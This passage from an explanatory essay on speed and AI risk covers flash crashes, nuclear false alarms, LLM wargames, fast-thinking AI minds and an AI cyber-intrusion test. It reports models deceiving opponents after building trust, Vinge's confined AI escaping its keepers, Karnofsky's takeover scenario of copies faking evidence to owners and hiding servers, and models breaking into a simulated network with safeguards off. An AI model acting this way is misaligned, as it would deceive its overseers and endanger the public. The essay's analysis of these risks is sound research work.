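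Both cases also involved only the loss of money, which investors could replace, as Knight's did. A missile strike cannot be cancelled afterwards, as some trades can.

### Speed or a bad rule?

The fund had sold as many E-minis once before, within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The program used on 6 May had a rule that made it sell more whenever trading became busier, so the speed that seems to explain the crash was itself a result of the rule.

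The rule used trading volume as a sign of how much selling the market could absorb. The regulators concluded that heavy volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market. The program's objective was misspecified, much like that of Wiener's bottle factory. A minimum price would have halted the program early in the crash, however fast its computers were. A slower sale under the same rule would have given buyers time to notice that E-minis had become cheap.

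Knight's failure similarly began with an error, the missing counter, and speed multiplied it from a few hundred unwanted trades to 4 million. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect a server, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to do so and had no automatic limit that would do it for them.

The high-frequency firms are harder to fit into this pattern, because nothing was obviously wrong with their rules. A firm that avoids holding many contracts is being careful, but when all the firms try to sell their contracts at the same moment, they can only pass them to one another at lower and lower prices. No person or machine had the goal of crashing the market. Fast systems can therefore fail together even when none of them has a dangerous goal or a fault.

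Neither episode shows any sign of instrumental subgoals. The fund's program did not try to get more contracts to sell, hide its orders or prevent anyone from cancelling them. It could do little except sell E-minis, and when the exchange stopped trading, it could only wait. That made the five-second pause much easier to design, since the engineers did not have to plan for a program that would try to get around it.

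### AI agents that trade alike

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether AI agents could repeat the pattern. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, as a possible systemic risk, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations and scenario exercises. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

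Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the concern most fully in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (2026). She warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Similar responses did amplify volatility on 6 May 2010, but drifting objectives were not a danger then, because the fund's program could not acquire a different objective.

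Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything agents do. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank and its partners are considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She said firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

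Whether AI agents would act alike depends partly on how they work. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Some were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, and others were large language models, which reason from a written description of the situation. The Q-learning investors all withdrew together even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to a "hot stove" effect, in which a program that has once lost money by staying in stops trying it and so never learns that staying is usually safe.

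The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When its condition was middling, they coordinated poorly and their choices were hard to predict. This is somewhat reassuring about herding, but a simulated fund is much simpler than a market, and real agents may have more in common with each other. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, by a hydrologist who had never traded before, argues that amateurs are now building thousands of trading agents on the same few AI models. It criticises regulators for watching the banks when many of these agents will belong to people at home.

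In November 2026 Hall went further than he had a year earlier, warning that trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that both individual agents and groups of them are hard to control. A circuit breaker can deal with agents that merely sell at the same time, but agents that collude may do harm at prices that look normal and so wouldn't trigger it.

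## Nuclear warning and the minutes left to decide

A nuclear missile would take about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, in either direction. In that time, people have to detect the launch, decide whether it is real and choose how to respond. A false alarm from a sensor could lead to catastrophe if they have no time to check it, even if no machine involved has a goal.

### From launch to decision

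A US infrared satellite would detect a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Crews at warning centres would then have to identify the attack and report it to senior commanders, who would brief the president on the available strikes and their effects. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that this leaves the president two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the president's time at less than 10 minutes, but that includes time to absorb the information.

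The president faces this deadline because of a policy called launch under attack, which keeps open the option of firing US land-based missiles after Russia has launched its own but before those can destroy the American ones on the ground. According to NTI, crews need about two minutes to launch land-based missiles and 12 to launch from submarines. That leaves everyone else involved at most 28 minutes for a land-based launch and 18 for a submarine launch. Once the president has given the order, nobody can take it back.

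Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive much sooner. A figure of six minutes has circulated since the 1980s, but the evidence for it is weak. One contributor to the message-board thread *Minimal sub-launched ballistic missile flight time* doubted it because a solid-fuel rocket cannot stop burning early. To hit a nearby target, it would have to fly a very high arc, which takes about as long as a distant shot. If six minutes is right, detection and a land-based launch would take three of them.

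The response-time condition works differently here than on the road, because a quick response can itself do irreversible harm. A driver who sees a fallen tree does harm by reacting too late. A president who reacts too late to a real attack loses the land-based missiles, but one who launches them because of a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

Governments chose this arrangement long before modern AI. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised the White House, noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The first warning radars gave 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The declassified records it published include a 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggesting that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Launch on warning entered the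 official US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, although it had critics inside the government.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had the same problem, and it built a satellite warning system called Oko to gain a few more minutes. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defence Forces, was working a 12-hour shift at Oko's command centre near Moscow (Korducki, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025). Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov later said he just sat and stared at it for a few seconds (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). The computer then reported four more missiles, making five.

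The warning came at a bad time. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. By then the Soviet Union expected an American attack, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*. RFE/RL reports that Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He refused to report it as a confirmed strike.

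Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the alert false. The main one was that he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar was more reliable, though it would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

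Those minutes were useful because the radar could provide separate evidence. But Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning required no waiting. It showed only five missiles, and he knew a real attack would probably involve many more. If programmers had foreseen this kind of mistake, they could have written a rule that flagged five missiles as implausible, and the computer would have applied it instantly. An obedient officer might have passed the warning on even with an hour to decide.

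A report from Petrov might not have led to war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, but he thought nobody would have questioned it. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC, as quoted in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. The United States has also received several false warnings of nuclear attack, so the danger was not limited to one faulty Soviet system.

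### The flash war argument

In 1983 the machine only raised an alarm. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, fears what could happen if machines also respond. In a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, excerpted on the website of his think tank, CNAS (2018), he compared the stock market's flash crashes with a possible "flash war".

He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each military speeds up its systems because its rivals are doing the same, until events move too fast for people to intervene. In his account, the automated systems on the two sides then react to each other and escalate in ways neither government chose. In 2010 an exchange could halt trading automatically because buyers and sellers were both subject to its rules, but no one has that power over two armies.

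A dialogue between US and Chinese security experts produced a more concrete scenario in September 2026. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates before officials on either side have worked out what happened. If the incident affected a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

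The analogy with markets is limited because trading programs had permission to trade, whereas a nuclear flash war would require machines with permission to launch. There is little sign of a rush to grant that permission. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, which is more interested in AI for planning and intelligence. It is easier to imagine a fast exchange of cyberattacks that leaves a confused president with a few minutes to decide than the push-button war Wiener wrote about in 1960.

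A government might still automate its nuclear forces for reasons that have little to do with speed. The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", could under certain conditions pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz on another motive. A leader who hands the decision to a computer in advance can no longer back down, which makes a threat more believable.

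They tested this on more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public, using a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. When a computer controlled the strike, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their minds. A slow computer would make the threat as credible as a fast one would, if nobody could overrule it.

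### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders take advice from AI in a crisis, they will need to know whether it tends to push them towards war. Researchers have tested for this by having language models play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

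In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros tested AI models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings where they did very badly as a result.

Payne's 2026 experiment was closer to a real crisis. It ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is now among the strongest models. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software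 sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels. Tactical weapons are for use on a battlefield, and strategic ones are for use against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
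| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The final column covers three cases of all-out war, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule turned a smaller but still extreme choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time when threatened with nuclear weapons.

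Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike just before time ran out. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in deadline games, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%.

In these games, a deadline was the turn on which a losing position became final. The models went through the same steps of reasoning on every turn, with or without a deadline, so the games don't show what happens when a president or other decision-maker has less time to think. They bear more directly on launch under attack, where a leader who waits may lose the missiles, because GPT-5.2 became far more dangerous when waiting meant defeat. Payne warns, however, that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from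 that of the scenarios they belonged to.

The models also deceived one another. At low stakes Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it reached nuclear levels it usually went further than announced. Payne interprets this as deliberately building trust to exploit it. If he is right, building trust was an instrumental subgoal, though in a contest that Payne had set up.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a simpler design. Nine models each made one choice, in the last round of a scripted conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them would win the game without risk of retaliation. The researchers varied only the language of the prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about time pressure. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the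 decision as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a real government.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Payne's results encouraged too much focus on AI launching nuclear weapons, at the expense of more realistic threats. The 1983 alarm supports part of that argument, since a faulty warning can reach a human decision-maker even if no AI has the power to launch.

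### Whether faster analysis gives people more time

Machines that speed up warning could give people more time to decide. Suppose staff need 12 minutes to confirm an attack and software cuts this to four. A president who would have had three minutes to decide would then have 11. One way to save time is to let separate command posts see satellite data simultaneously, an approach described in The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack*.

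AI might also catch false alarms. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) grants that AI is well suited in principle to combining data from many sensors and quickly identifying threats. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the US military to use language models to understand how crises escalate. But he thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

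This case for speed is reasonable, but Oko was also supposed to give leaders more time, and it produced the false alarm. Faster processing could not have produced the radar evidence sooner, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view. Commanders may also use the time they save to act sooner. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in the Iran war, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds and let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

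### Promises to keep people in the decision

In September 2024 China declined to sign a summit declaration that people, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation was the first such step between the two countries, according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

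Wider commitments have been harder to agree on. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. The United States, Britain and France had jointly endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. They may have objected to the resolution's scope, since it covered the systems used to make and carry out those decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

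The latest US–Chinese position dates from November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration does not mention AI (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

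This understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in the US–Chinese dialogue, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the term for very different amounts of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

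Even a well-defined promise of this kind would settle who decides but would not give that person time to think. A president who approves a launch after two minutes because a screen shows incoming missiles has kept the promise. War on the Rocks therefore proposes that governments also set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and test the whole system against it, as regulators do for civil nuclear safety.

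### How much of the danger is speed

If the 1983 alarm had been for bombers still hours away, Soviet officers could have waited for radar and telephoned Washington. Missile speed therefore matters a great deal, but it comes from rocketry, and faster computers do not change it. If the missiles had been just as fast but Soviet policy had been to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion, the false alarm would have ended harmlessly within about half an hour, when nothing exploded.

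Leaders have only a few minutes to decide because the missiles are fast and a policy of prompt launch means retaliating before they land. The scale of the possible harm comes from the warheads. AI's speed has contributed little so far, though it could start or worsen a crisis that forces such a decision. Some critics of prompt launch want the United States to give up the option because the time pressure could lead to an accidental war. Its Cold War defenders argued that the country could not deter a massive attack with little warning unless it could retaliate even after one.

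Waiting is safe only for a country whose weapons can survive a first strike, and missile submarines are valuable because they are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on this ability to strike back. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss future AI that could reveal submarines hidden in the oceans. A government that feared losing its submarines would have a new reason to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, even if the AI took days to find them.

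## A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than people

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-wrote the *TASRA* taxonomy of AI risks, proposed a thought experiment in which the time pressure comes from how fast an AI thinks, rather than from how fast missiles fly, as in a nuclear crisis. He had spent about 12 years arguing that AI could endanger humanity, and people kept asking him for a story of how it would happen. When he told one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and stopped worrying until they heard another. He wanted an argument that would hold whichever story came true, and he based it on speed.

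### People as still as plants

Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells can fire. From this, Critch concluded that digital minds might eventually think ten million times faster than people. A reader of Critch's post worked out that the figure probably comes from dividing the billion steps a second of a 1-gigahertz chip by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell fires.

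A mind that fast would have almost six months to think in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react to a fallen tree, and it would experience ten million years in one calendar year. People would seem as motionless to it as plants or rocks. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants and insects, and Critch fears that a digital civilisation would show as little for people, perhaps taking them apart for fuel or carbon. The argument doesn't require a single AI system to be in command, because an economy of many separate systems would have the same speed advantage.

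Critch illustrated this with a video of people on a station platform, which he said was slowed down about 100 times. Most of the people look like statues. He tried the argument on around 30 people and showed about half of them the video. Everyone seemed more thoughtful once he had compared people to plants, and those who saw the video spent much longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This informal trial measured how persuasive the video is, not how fast AI will be.

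The slowdown may also be smaller than Critch said. A reader pointed out that the artist, Adam Magyar, had filmed at 1,300 frames a second and that the video plays at 50, which makes it 26 times slower than life. If the train takes two minutes to stop on screen, a hundredfold slowdown would mean that it really stopped in 1.2 seconds, which would have thrown the passengers to the floor. A 26-fold slowdown would mean that it stopped in a more believable 4.6 seconds. The correction does little harm to Critch's case, because it means that people look like statues at an even smaller speed difference than he thought, although people waiting for a train do not move much anyway.

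A more serious gap in the argument is the lack of any reason for fast minds to want people's carbon. Farmers clear a forest because they want the land, and they would leave it standing if they didn't, however slowly trees grow. One reader doubted that a superintelligence would bother with human bodies when better fuels and easier sources of carbon are all around. Critch himself wrote that speed "isn't necessary, isn't sufficient", though he considered it very important in many scenarios.

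### From one switch to a whole mind

We can't work out how fast a whole mind could run by comparing a single transistor with a single neuron. Several of Critch's readers thought a ten-million-fold speed-up was far too high. Every step of a computation gives off heat, and a machine doing a whole brain's work at transistor speed would have to shed an enormous amount of it. One reader expected AI hardware to become more like the brain and lose much of its advantage in clock speed. Another noted that even the image-recognition programs of the time had trouble keeping up with 60 frames a second, but found a hundredfold speed-up entirely plausible and thought the argument mostly still worked at that speed.

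A more careful estimate appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It supposes that a computer needs a thousand consecutive transistor steps to do the work of one neural spike. A chip taking a billion steps a second could then get through a million consecutive spikes in the time a neuron takes to fire 100 times, so the digital mind would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that, but would be surprised if it took well over a thousand consecutive steps. They offer the number as a guide to what physics allows, not as a forecast.

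A mind also doesn't have to run every part at full speed. One of Critch's readers suggested that it could put the skills it needs most urgently into a small, fast network and consult a slower one when it had time. Similarly, a fly escapes a human hand by reacting sooner with a far smaller brain.

Amodei expects powerful AI to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, far below Critch's ten million and Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000. "Thousands of times faster" is therefore a guess about what might one day be possible. But even at 100 times human speed, a mind would do a century of human thinking in a year.

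### What keeps its own pace

Thinking faster does not let a mind make the drone it controls fly faster. The drone still needs time to turn, aim, refuel and undergo repairs. The energy needed to move something grows with the square of its speed, so moving it 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy, and nobody has built drones to withstand that. The speed of light also limits communication. At that speed, a message from London to Sydney takes about 0.06 seconds, which would feel like nearly a week to a mind running ten million times faster than a person.

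People are another source of delay. An AI system that needs somebody to sign a contract or weld a beam must wait while they do it. It also needs to know what its opponents are planning, which they could hide by meeting in a room without electronics.

Critch's defenders answered the last point by asking readers to imagine a war in which one side has a perfectly secure meeting room but can use it only four days a year. People would be at roughly the same disadvantage against a mind 100 times faster than theirs, and the secure room would not help them much.

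They also described how a fast mind might get round its lack of a body. It could talk to thousands of people on the phone at once, giving each its full attention and checking facts before every sentence. It could earn money online, found a company and hire employees for physical work. A sceptic replied that such a scheme would still move only as fast as its human helpers, who might well become suspicious, and that revolutions have often depended on leaders people could meet in person.

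Neither side could settle how much these delays would matter. The best reply to the sceptics was that if waiting for people slows an AI system down, a company or army that lets its systems act without waiting will gain an edge over its rivals. Some delays come from physics and will remain, but others exist only because someone insists on approving each step, and those are the delays that give people a chance to notice a mistake.

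### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument in 1967 that shows how much a delay matters. He was concerned with computers in which engineers had sped up only part of the work. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of it becomes *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job therefore goes faster by a factor of

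*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).*

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for deliveries. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in a little over two hours, but the deliveries still take 10 days, so it completes the project about 9.9 times faster. If only one of the 100 days is spent waiting, it completes the project about 91 times faster.

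| Share of the work sped up | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If *p* is the share of a project's work that is thinking, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most 1/(1 − *p*) times, which is 10 when nine-tenths of the work is thinking. For a 100-day project with ten days of deliveries, the dispute over whether minds could run 1,000 or ten million times faster hardly matters, because the difference is only about two hours. Cutting the deliveries from ten days to one would save nine days.

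People's response times stay the same when an AI works faster. Even if it went only 9.9 times faster, a hostile plan that would take a human organisation two years would take about ten and a half weeks. That is enough time to evacuate a building or disconnect a data centre, but not to pass most laws.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a faster machine tend to give it bigger problems. If a mind 1,000 times faster than a person spends one hour in ten waiting and thinks for the other nine, it does 9,000 hours' worth of human thinking, about 900 times as much as a person would do in the same ten hours. It could not make a delivery arrive sooner, but it could prepare for ways the delivery might go wrong while it waits.

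### How much of the work is thinking

The value of *p* varies greatly from task to task. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) describes three barriers that a superintelligent system would face. Some problems may be too hard even for it. Others take resources. Finding the Higgs boson, for example, required a huge particle accelerator, however clever the physicists were. And some questions need experiments, because the answers depend on accidents of history. Nielsen argues that even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would need observation, not just pure thought, to discover that human bodies use DNA.

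Thinking achieves much more where people already have an accurate theory. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Its inventors found it by reasoning about existing ideas, without needing a laboratory.

AI Impacts describes a similar split as one possible outcome if many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Science would then have a brief golden age, with very fast progress only where thinking was the main bottleneck, "e.g. not in medicine". AI Impacts guesses that there is a lot of room, but isn't sure. It also warns against confusing a brilliant individual with a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. If those people had spent three years only thinking, one mind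 1,000 times faster than a person would have needed 300 years to match them, and a mind ten million times faster would have needed 11 days. But much of the work was building and running factories to produce uranium and plutonium, which neither mind could have sped up much.

In 2024 Amodei proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", a term borrowed from economics. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He called the view that such shortages would make extra intelligence nearly useless as implausible as the opposite view. He expected the truth to be a messy mixture of the two that differs from task to task.

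### Vinge's dog and the locked house

All of these calculations assume that a fast mind is at least as good as a human one. Vinge illustrated the problem with a dog's mind that runs at very high speed for a thousand years without reaching a human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours of ordinary time.

Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last 32 seconds for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

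Vinge thought a human mind could escape confinement through speed alone. He doubted only that speed could turn one kind of mind into another. He based his best guesses about the future on minds of higher quality, which he believed most speculation had neglected.

Vinge's locked-house argument also assumes, without saying so, that the prisoner wants to get out. Readers supply this goal themselves because they picture themselves as the prisoner. A chess program running a million times faster in the same house would just play more chess. Whether an AI system would try to leave depends on its task and on whether leaving would help with it, and its speed affects neither.

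Speed without insight is dangerous wherever repeating a simple action is enough to do harm. A dog might well open a garden gate by pawing at the latch long enough, even though it could not prove a theorem in a thousand years. Knight Capital's trading system had no insight and lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

A lone human mind might not do much better than the dog. AI Impacts contrasts Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people discovered before him and passed on. A fast mind that had to start from nothing would be in Alice's position. But AI systems learn from much of what people have written, and AI Impacts guesses that they will be better than people at using it.

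### Karnofsky's army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being faster or cleverer than people, as long as there was enough of it. This is the collective form in Bostrom's scheme. Starting from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power human-level AI would need, Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each.

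The copies would number more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most readers would worry about them even though they had no bodies on Earth.

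One reader objected that a developer that had spent 99% of its budget on training could not afford to run so many copies. Karnofsky replied that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could surely raise as much again once the project had worked. His figures are rough, but even if his estimate were ten times too high, the developer could still run 30 million copies.

Karnofsky assumed the copies' goal, asking readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He left the reason for later essays. According to a summary on Cold Takes, advanced AI could bring down civilisation "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal". Karnofsky was asking whether such an attack could succeed, and he thought anyone who answered yes should worry even before knowing whether AI would attempt it.

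The copies' other aims follow from that goal. In Karnofsky's scenario they look for money, human allies and property where nobody can switch off their servers. They might behave well for years while they waited for a chance, or fake evidence that they were still working for their owners. These are instrumental subgoals, and they would be of little use to 300 million copies that only wanted to do their owners' accounts.

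The copies would also have to share the goal. Another reader argued that powerful AI systems whose goals differed even slightly might fight one another instead. Karnofsky thought there was at least a reasonable chance that systems developed in very similar ways would have much in common. AI Impacts treats the matter as a question of how much of the world's thinking AI systems do, and how much of that thinking they direct at their own goals rather than the work people gave them. In his calculation, Karnofsky estimates the first amount but assumes that the second is large.

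### A task with little to wait for

Breaking into a computer network is one of the few harmful tasks that software can do almost entirely on other computers, without waiting for deliveries or factories. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well AI systems can break into such networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

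| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

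A run that takes fifteen hours is far too slow for the world to seem frozen, as it does in Critch's video. A security team watching the network would have had many chances to notice the intruder and disconnect it. But if a company's staff went home at six in the evening, a median run starting then would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, and the fastest would finish before midnight. The cost matters at least as much as the speed. At the median price, an attacker could pay for a hundred simultaneous runs for about $17,000, a small-scale example of Karnofsky's point about numbers.

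GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, which suggests that it differed from the other two models in quality, not just speed. But AISI noted that bigger budgets could improve results, so the older model might have succeeded eventually with enough time and money.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI pointed out that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace the defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team, but Help Net Security also quotes him as saying that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

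AISI told the models what to achieve but not how, so they had to choose their own intermediate steps. Because gaining access was the assigned goal, their success is not evidence that they would seek access while doing something else.

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Only in April had Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, as quoted by Engadget. The models took hours to get through the network, long enough for somebody to step in, but better models came sooner than AISI had planned for.

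## The speed-up of AI research in 2026

Better models may be arriving so quickly partly because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments, so each model helps them build the next. In the full version of this, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help. These changes take months, but safety testers, company boards and parliaments still need to finish their work before a new model makes it outdated.

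### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

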